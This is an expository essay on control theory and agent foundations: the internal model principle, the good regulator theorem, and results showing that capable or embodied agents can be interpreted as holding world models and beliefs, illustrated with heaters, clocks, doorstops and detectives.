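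ψ(h′ | next y) ∝ Σₕ ψ(h | y) κ(h′, s | h)

Here "next y" is the machine's state after input s, and ∝ means you rescale the right-hand side so the probabilities add up to one. The condition must hold for every input that the machine's supposed beliefs allow.

One of their examples is a machine that watches a series of coin tosses and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose the coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and you start with even odds. Each head then doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the machine is in state 3, you can interpret it as believing that the coin favours heads at odds of 8 to 1. After a tail it moves to state 2, which stands for odds of 4 to 1, as Bayes' theorem requires.

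But you could suppose instead that the two possible biases are three-quarters and one-quarter. State 3 would then mean odds of 27 to 1 and state 2 odds of 9 to 1, and the updates would be just as consistent. Virgo and colleagues accept that one machine can have several interpretations and that its internal dynamics don't determine which is correct. If you connected the machine to a traffic sensor, it would still update as if its inputs came from a coin.

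This is permissive, but it has limits. Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to be uncertain about. Virgo and colleagues show that a machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial one only if some of its transitions are impossible. A finite machine so noisy that any state can follow any other, whatever the input, therefore has only the trivial interpretation. The theory also doesn't need the machine and its surroundings to settle into a steady state, which is one of the requirements on Baltieri's list for the free energy principle.

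### Turning the model upside down

For the controller, Baltieri and colleagues replace probabilities with possibilities. A *possibilistic belief* is the set of states that might be the actual one. If your keys could be in the hall or the car, your belief is {hall, car}, with no probability assigned to either. To update the belief, you work out where each possibility could lead and drop whatever conflicts with what you observe.

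A structural model gives you beliefs of this kind if you run it backwards. The map μ takes each state of X to a state of M, so each state m of M has a set of states that μ sends to it:

belief(m) = {x : μ(x) = m}

This is what someone who knew only m could conclude about X. It remains to check that the beliefs update properly.

Suppose a wheel turns through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 and back to 0, moving one position per step. In positions 1 and 3 it opens a tap that lets a litre of water into a tank. A controller with two states pumps out a litre whenever it is in state 1, and its job is to keep the water at a fixed mark. Take it as given that the system has settled, with the water at the mark and the controller in step with the wheel. From then on the controller just alternates between 0 and 1:

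| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Controller state | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Belief about the wheel | {0, 2} | {1, 3} | {0, 2} | {1, 3} |

The controller doesn't need to measure the water, so it runs open loop. The wheel's position fixes everything else, so the lockstep assumption holds too. The map μ sends each position to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and it commutes with the dynamics because turning the wheel by one position always changes the parity of the position. When μ is read backwards, state 0 stands for the belief that the wheel is at 0 or 2, and state 1 for the belief that it is at 1 or 3. If the wheel is at 0 or 2 now, it will be at 1 or 3 next, which is the belief that the controller's next state stands for. The same holds in the other direction, so the belief that the controller's current state stands for is always true.

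Baltieri and colleagues prove that this works for every structural model of an autonomous system. To their knowledge, they are the first to formally connect the control theorists' models with Bayesian filtering. They also point out two ways in which the resulting reasoner is peculiar.

The controller ignores its observations. In the hidden Markov model attached to it, the observation at each step is the wheel's current position. The real wheel goes from 0 to 1, so observing 0 is enough to predict 1, but the controller moves to {1, 3} regardless. This still counts as consistent because the wheel in the interpretation is less regular than the real one and might go from 0 to either 1 or 3. Knowing the exact position of such a wheel wouldn't improve the controller's prediction, so the belief update is correct Bayesian reasoning about the wheel in the interpretation.

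If somebody knocked the real wheel forward by one position, the belief would become false and the water would move away from its mark. A good controller would then start measuring again, but the theorem leaves out this part of its behaviour.

The reasoner's beliefs also never overlap, because the map μ gives each wheel position exactly one label. Ordinary beliefs can overlap. A doctor might first think that a patient has flu or a cold, and after a test think that it is a cold or an allergy. No structural model can produce both beliefs, because both include a cold. A structural model also can't describe the coin-watching machine, whose beliefs all include both coins because it never rules either out. So although every structural model has a Bayesian interpretation, many Bayesian interpretations don't come from structural models. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control theorists'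 definition is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view.

Wonham's version has an extra condition, detectability, which requires the controller's behaviour to eventually distinguish every state of the environment. Under that condition, the controller contains an exact copy of the environment's dynamics. The wheel's controller never distinguishes 0 from 2, so the condition fails. Wonham then merges the states that the controller can't tell apart, which leaves a wheel with two positions and a controller that copies it perfectly. This gives an exact model of a simplified environment, whereas the Bayesian version gives a coarse model of the full one.

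Either way, the environment is partly the analyst's choice. Wonham had earlier called it a "convenient fiction" for specifying which disturbances a controller must handle. Baltieri and colleagues say their result makes this clearer, since the world in an interpretation only has to satisfy the consistency equation and needn't match the physical world. That seems right, but it limits what neuroscientists can conclude from the theorem. The theorem would be poor evidence that brains are Bayesian, because brains, unlike the theorem's reasoner, learn from what they sense.

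### What alignment researchers wanted from the principle

Some alignment researchers hope to prove *selection theorems*, which infer a system's internal structure from the behaviour that training or evolution selects for. In particular, they want to know when a system that steers the world towards a goal must contain a world model and a search process. A theorem that every good regulator contains a model of its environment seems to address the world model half of that question. In *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, Alfred Harwood explains that he, Alex Altair and Jose Faustino had wondered whether small changes would turn the principle into a selection theorem, but he decided that it would take a lot of work.

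Harwood thinks the proof is correct, and he likes that, in its notion of a model, the controller follows how the environment changes. In the good regulator theorem, the controller's state depends only on the environment's state at one moment. He objects to the assumptions and to how little they rule out. In the comments on his companion post, *The Internal Model Principle*, a reader asked whether the theorem just assumes its conclusion. "That sounds about right," Harwood replied, adding that the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions.

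Harwood's simplest example is a pair of accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. You can read the state of either from the other, so in the principle's sense each models the other. But if you smash the clock in Brighton, the one in Aberystwyth keeps running as before, and Harwood wants a world model to respond when the world changes. He also retells an example from Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. High and low waves alternate every hour on a beach. The first wave either throws a radioactive rock far up the sand or drags it to the seabed, and the rock stays there. From the rock's position and its radioactivity, which shows how many hours have passed, you can work out whether the current wave is high or low. The rock therefore "models" the waves, although it controls nothing. Thobani concludes that the principle's definition of a model is far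 too permissive, and that a real model has to make predictions that an agent can use.

These examples work against the version Harwood discusses, which starts with a system that is already in its good states. They are weaker against the environment theorem of Baltieri and colleagues, where the system has to reach those states from any starting point and then move in lockstep with the environment. Two unconnected clocks fail this test because if they start an hour apart, they stay an hour apart. The rock fails as well, because a high wave can occur with a rock on the beach after an even number of hours or a rock on the seabed after an odd number. A radio-controlled clock would pass if it corrects itself whenever it differs from the transmitter and otherwise runs by itself, and it would also respond to the hammer. The lockstep assumption may be hard to motivate, but it excludes some coincidences.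 Under the whole-system theorem, which doesn't use that assumption, each of the unconnected clocks is still a trivial model of the pair.

Harwood's other objections apply to both versions. The controller models the world only in the good states, but an agent trying to reach a good state needs to understand the bad one it is in. The principle classifies states only as good or not good, so it can't describe a system that gradually improves things. Nothing requires the controller's actions to affect the environment. Harwood also shares the four authors' doubts about the open-loop assumption, since many successful controllers correct themselves constantly and never reduce their error to exactly zero.

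Randomness makes this last problem worse. If the waves on the beach came in an unpredictable order, an autonomous controller would soon lose track of them unless it observed them, however well it had started. Harwood points out that in the good regulator theorem and similar results, controllers respond to a random environment without modelling how it changes, while in the internal model principle they model the changes but don't respond to them. He would like a theorem in which controllers do both.

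## A good regulator theorem for embodied agents

The good regulator theorem has the boldest title of any result connecting control with models, but what it proves is modest. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a single act of regulation. A situation arises, the regulator takes an action, and the situation and action together determine an outcome. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for instance, the situation includes the bird's angle and the wind, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby describe a regulator by the probability that it takes each action in each situation. They call it optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by the entropy

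H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the overall probability of outcome z.

Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes produced outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same situation. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever is more common overall, so it wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in the same situation. If it still chooses at random between actions, the choice doesn't affect the outcome, so you can remove the randomness. The action is then a function of the situation, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model. They concluded that making models is no longer optional for designers of regulators, and that a brain must model its environment to regulate well.

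### Why the 1970 proof falls short of its title

In a room with two identical heaters, a regulator could toss a coin on cold days to decide which one to use. It would regulate as well as any other, but its action wouldn't be a function of the weather, so it wouldn't be a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. The "every" in their title is wrong by their own account, since their comments on the theorem acknowledge optimal regulators that aren't models and call them "all unnecessarily complex".

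Their sense of "model" is a bigger problem. If a room stays at 20 degrees whatever the weather, the simplest optimal regulator does nothing, and "do nothing" counts as a model of the weather because a constant function is still a function. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, also points out that the proof gives the regulator the situation directly, so it never has to work anything out. He writes that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. In 2016, the mathematician John Baez got stuck on the paper and stated his own guess at what the theorem should be.

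A commenter on Wentworth's post also objects to entropy as a measure of success. If the streets tend to fill up with garbage, a regulator can make the outcome very predictable by letting them fill up. Another commenter replies that Conant and Ashby never claimed that low entropy means good outcomes. That is true, but it makes the name "good regulator" rather misleading.

People still take the title literally. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that computation is enough for consciousness, accepts that regulation requires an internal model and gives the thermostat as an example.

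Meanwhile, artificial life researchers were building agents that seemed to work without models. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described toy vehicles with light sensors connected directly to their motors. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, a light on the left speeds up the right wheel and the vehicle turns towards the light, even though nothing in the vehicle looks like a model of the light.

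### Beliefs from a set that the system never leaves

Virgo and colleagues, the four researchers who gave the internal model principle its Bayesian interpretation, set out to account for both the slogan and the apparent counterexamples. They presented their theorem at the artificial life conference in October 2025. It requires that an observer be able to interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but the regulator doesn't have to resemble what it regulates.

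The agent has internal states x. In state x it takes the action r(x), and when it receives a sensor reading s it moves to the state u(x, s). The environment has states y and a rule e, which takes its current state and the agent's action to a new state and a sensor reading. One step of the coupled system is

(next y, s) = e(y, r(x))
next x = u(x, s)

The agent acts, the environment responds with a sensor reading, and then the agent's state changes. The reading can leave out most of the environment, as sensor readings do for any animal or robot.

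The *good set* G contains the acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. For a thermostat, G restricts the room's temperature. For an animal, it might restrict only the animal's own body temperature, and the theorem still gives the animal a model of its surroundings. An agent is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set* R of combinations that is

- non-empty
- forward-closed, so that the system never leaves it once inside
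- contained in G

A system that starts in R stays in acceptable states forever, but it need not reach R if it starts elsewhere. This condition is much weaker than those of the internal model principle, which relies on settling, open-loop and lockstep assumptions and on a controller that could observe the whole plant.

The observer can now attribute a belief and a goal to each agent state:

belief(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}
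goal(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}

The belief contains the environment states that can accompany x while the system is in R, and the goal contains the environment states that would be acceptable. Both are possibilistic, meaning that they don't assign probabilities to the states.

To see how such beliefs should change, suppose you know only that the environment's state is somewhere in a set B. You take action a and receive reading s. The states that remain possible are

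update(B, a, s) = {next y : e(y, a) = (next y, s) for some y in B}

The beliefs are *consistent* if, for every agent state and reading, the agent's next belief includes everything in the updated set. That belief may include more, because Virgo and colleagues let a reasoner forget things it no longer needs.

They prove that an agent is a good regulator, with good set G and regulating set R, exactly when its beliefs are consistent, every belief lies inside the corresponding goal, and at least one belief is non-empty. The proof matches the conditions one by one:

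1. R is non-empty exactly when some agent state has a non-empty belief.
2. R lies inside G exactly when each belief lies inside its goal.
3. R is forward-closed exactly when the beliefs are consistent. If y is in belief(x), then (x, y) is in R. Forward closure puts the next pair in R too, which means that the next y is in the next belief.

So the beliefs and goals are R and G divided up by agent state, and the theorem is close to a change of notation. But it still implies that if a system never leaves a certain set, an observer can treat it as a consistent reasoner, even without finding anything inside it that looks like a model.

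The theorem covers deterministic systems that move in discrete steps. Virgo and colleagues expect it to extend easily to systems with several possible next states, but say the extension to probabilities isn't obvious. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) applies the theorem to abstract observers that sense only a boundary of their surroundings.

### A heater that "believes" it is 1 degree

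Suppose a room's temperature can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. A heater that is on adds 1 and a heater that is off subtracts 1, within those limits. The heater then senses the new temperature, switching on at 0 or 1 and off at 2 or 3. The acceptable temperatures are 1 and 2, so there are four acceptable combinations:

| Heater | Temperature | Next heater | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 1 | off | 2 |
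| off | 2 | on | 1 |
| on | 2 | off | 3 |
| off | 1 | on | 0 |

From the states in the bottom two rows, the room immediately becomes too hot or too cold. The states in the top two rows lead to each other forever, so the only regulating set is R = {(on, 1), (off, 2)}. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is 1 and "off" as the belief that it is 2. These beliefs also update correctly. If the temperature is 1 and the heater is on, the next temperature must be 2, so the reading is 2 and the heater switches off.

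If somebody turns the heater on when the room is already at 2, the attributed belief is false. The next reading is 3, which that belief rules out, and the consistency rule doesn't constrain what the heater believes after such a reading. In practice the heater switches off, and a step later the room is at 2 and the belief is true again. The theorem doesn't explain this recovery. Alfred Harwood's complaint about the internal model principle, that it describes a controller only once things are going well, applies to this theorem too.

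Suppose there is also weather that alternates between sun and rain at every step. The weather doesn't affect the temperature, and the heater can't sense the weather. The largest regulating set includes both kinds of weather at each temperature, so "on" means "the temperature is 1, and it is either sunny or rainy", as you would expect of a heater with no information about the weather.

The observer could instead choose a smaller set. If the heater is on at 1 degree in the sun, it will be off at 2 degrees in the rain, then on at 1 degree in the sun again. Those two combinations alone form a regulating set. "On" then means "it is 1 degree and sunny", and if the system starts in this set, the belief is always true. The heater's wiring is the same in both cases, but the observer has now used a fact about how the system started.

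### Doorstops and detectives

A doorstop has only one state, takes no readings and does nothing except hold a door open. If it works, it is a good regulator, so by the theorem it can be interpreted as having beliefs. Its single state stands for the belief that the environment is somewhere in R. At every step, the doorstop can be interpreted as reasoning that if the environment was in R, it still is. The environment may be very complicated in this interpretation, but the belief never changes, so Virgo and colleagues call the model trivial.

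An obvious objection is that we learn little about agents from a theorem that also applies to doorstops. If something with one state and no senses can have a model, then we learn almost nothing about a system by finding out that it has a model.

Virgo and colleagues reply that any theorem that every good regulator has a model must deal with doorstops, and theirs does so by letting models be more or less trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who searches for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect remains. The beliefs that the theorem attributes to the detective should reflect what the detective knows, because the detective's success depends on complicated feedback with the environment. They call such a system highly "intertwined" with its environment, and place many artificial life agents between the doorstop and the detective.

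This is a good defence of the theorem but not of its slogan. Because "every" includes even a doorstop, the interesting claims about agents have to come from how much their beliefs vary and what makes them vary. Virgo and colleagues don't define "intertwined" mathematically, and say there is much more to work out. The heater shows why a definition would be useful. It has two beliefs instead of one, but each depends only on the latest reading, whereas a detective has to combine this morning's clue with last week's. Virgo and colleagues also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model, since you can make a doorstop without one.

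Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, proposes a different repair, in which the amount of model is a number. Treat the world W and the regulator R as computer programs, and let K be the length of the shortest program that produces something. The regulator contains a model of the world to the extent that the two share information:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

Ruffini compares a record of the world's output with the regulator on and with it off, and calls the regulator good if switching it on makes the record simpler. If you assume in advance that shorter programs are more likely, a large improvement makes it unlikely that the world and regulator share little information. Exceptions are still possible. For example, a doorstop can turn a long, irregular record of a banging door into "open, open, open", but it is too simple to share much information with anything. Kolmogorov complexity,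 K, is also impossible to compute in general, so you would have to estimate it with a compression program.

### What the observer chooses

According to Virgo and colleagues, a system counts as a regulator only after an observer has decided which part of the world is the agent, what it is trying to do, and how it is doing it.

In the heater example, drawing the boundary means treating the heater as the agent and the room as its environment. The definitions are almost symmetrical, so an observer could swap the roles, just as one could treat the steam engine as the agent and the Watt governor as its environment. The good set G expresses what the system is trying to do. A designer can take it from a specification, while a biologist might base it on a hypothesis about an animal's evolutionary history. The regulating set R expresses how the system succeeds. In the weather example, the choice between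 two such sets changed what the heater "believed".

The heater's behaviour limits these choices. It always ends up warming the room to 2, so no regulating set exists for the goal of keeping the room at 0 or 1, and an observer can't interpret the heater as having that goal. An observer can call every temperature acceptable, but then any heater would succeed.

This way of attributing beliefs comes from attempts to formalise Dennett's intentional stance, including *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), which Virgo worked on with Simon McGregor. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature. Virgo and colleagues agree that another observer might attribute different beliefs and goals to the same system. But like Dennett, they hold that the patterns that make an interpretation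 possible are real properties of the system. For example, the heater alternates between two states in step with the room regardless of who is watching.

They are equally cautious about the claim that good regulators "have" models. They use "have" because the agent's states stand for beliefs, but concede that Anil Seth's other term, "being" a model, might fit better, since the observer supplies the interpretation.

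One could try to remove this dependence on observers by studying every possible boundary, goal and regulating set at once, or by scoring them numerically to find the best, as Virgo and colleagues suggest. Another option is to use biology to pick out a privileged goal, such as survival, with G containing the states in which the organism still exists. That would work better for a bacterium than for a thermostat, which does nothing to keep itself existing.

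Virgo and colleagues write that the theorem also arose partly from an effort to understand a 2019 version of Friston's free energy argument by removing its approximations and technical assumptions. In that argument, the map in step 6 of Baltieri's 2021 list, which he marked as an assumption, arises from a steady state, somewhat as the belief map arises from a forward-closed set. In the new theorem, the belief map follows from the definition of regulation. Virgo and colleagues say they don't know whether the theorem and the free energy principle are related in a precise way.

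### Recovering a model from a capable agent

One way to exclude doorstops is to require success at many different tasks, as Wentworth's repair of the 1970 theorem does. His regulator receives some data, stores a summary of it, and only then learns which game it has to play. Wentworth shows that if any two different states of knowledge call for different play in at least one game, the smallest summary that allows optimal play must carry the same information as the Bayesian posterior.

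In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop a related idea for agents that follow instructions. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability.

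You can then learn how the environment works by watching the agent choose. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor moves forward on 70% of its attempts. You ask it either to make 100 attempts and succeed at most k times, or to make 100 attempts and succeed more than k times, and its first action commits it to one option. When k is 20, a competent robot chooses "more than". When k is 90, it chooses "at most". It should switch at about 70, which reveals the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

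|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a true probability of 0.7, sequences of up to 201 sub-goals and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.05. If the agent's goals depend only on the next step, even optimal behaviour gives no information about the probabilities.

They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

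Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the heater, because the heater pursues one goal and can't take instructions. Virgo and colleagues need only one goal and allow an agent that senses very little, but they require it to succeed forever once it has started well. Richens and colleagues treat the agent as a black box and recover the environment's true probabilities from it. With the embodied theorem, by contrast, the observer must already know which environment states accompany each agent state to write down R, so the theorem can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar environment.

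Richens and colleagues, however, show only that the agent's policy determines a world model. They make no claim about whether the agent uses the model to plan, or about what it knows in any deeper sense. They are also wary of attributing beliefs to an agent from its behaviour. They point out that a goal and a set of beliefs might fit even a purely random policy, but that this wouldn't show that the policy required any learning. The same objection applies to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues can partly answer it, because the beliefs they attribute are at least true of the actual environment as long as the system stays in R. They suggest that their work could provide a theoretical basis for results like that of Richens and colleagues, though they don't derive either theorem from the other.

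Researchers have since relaxed some of the DeepMind team's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random and observe only part of their environment, so random choice doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average and asks what an agent's memory must contain. Nayebi's argument uses bets. If two options succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, always choosing the worse one loses three-quarters of the achievable success, so an agent that loses only 3% on average can choose wrongly at most 4% of the time.

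Now suppose the agent can't see the whole environment, and two histories call for opposite bets. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it will bet the same way and do badly after at least one. The agent can do well after both only if its memory distinguishes them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies a similar question for agents that must work out from experience which environment they are in.

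Nayebi's argument comes closer than the embodied theorem to explaining why a detective needs a model and a doorstop doesn't. The detective needs one because different clues call for different actions. The argument also limits what we can infer from success, because even a fully competent agent need not remember distinctions that its tasks never test. For example, a heater that only has to keep a room at 1 or 2 degrees can do so perfectly without tracking the weather.
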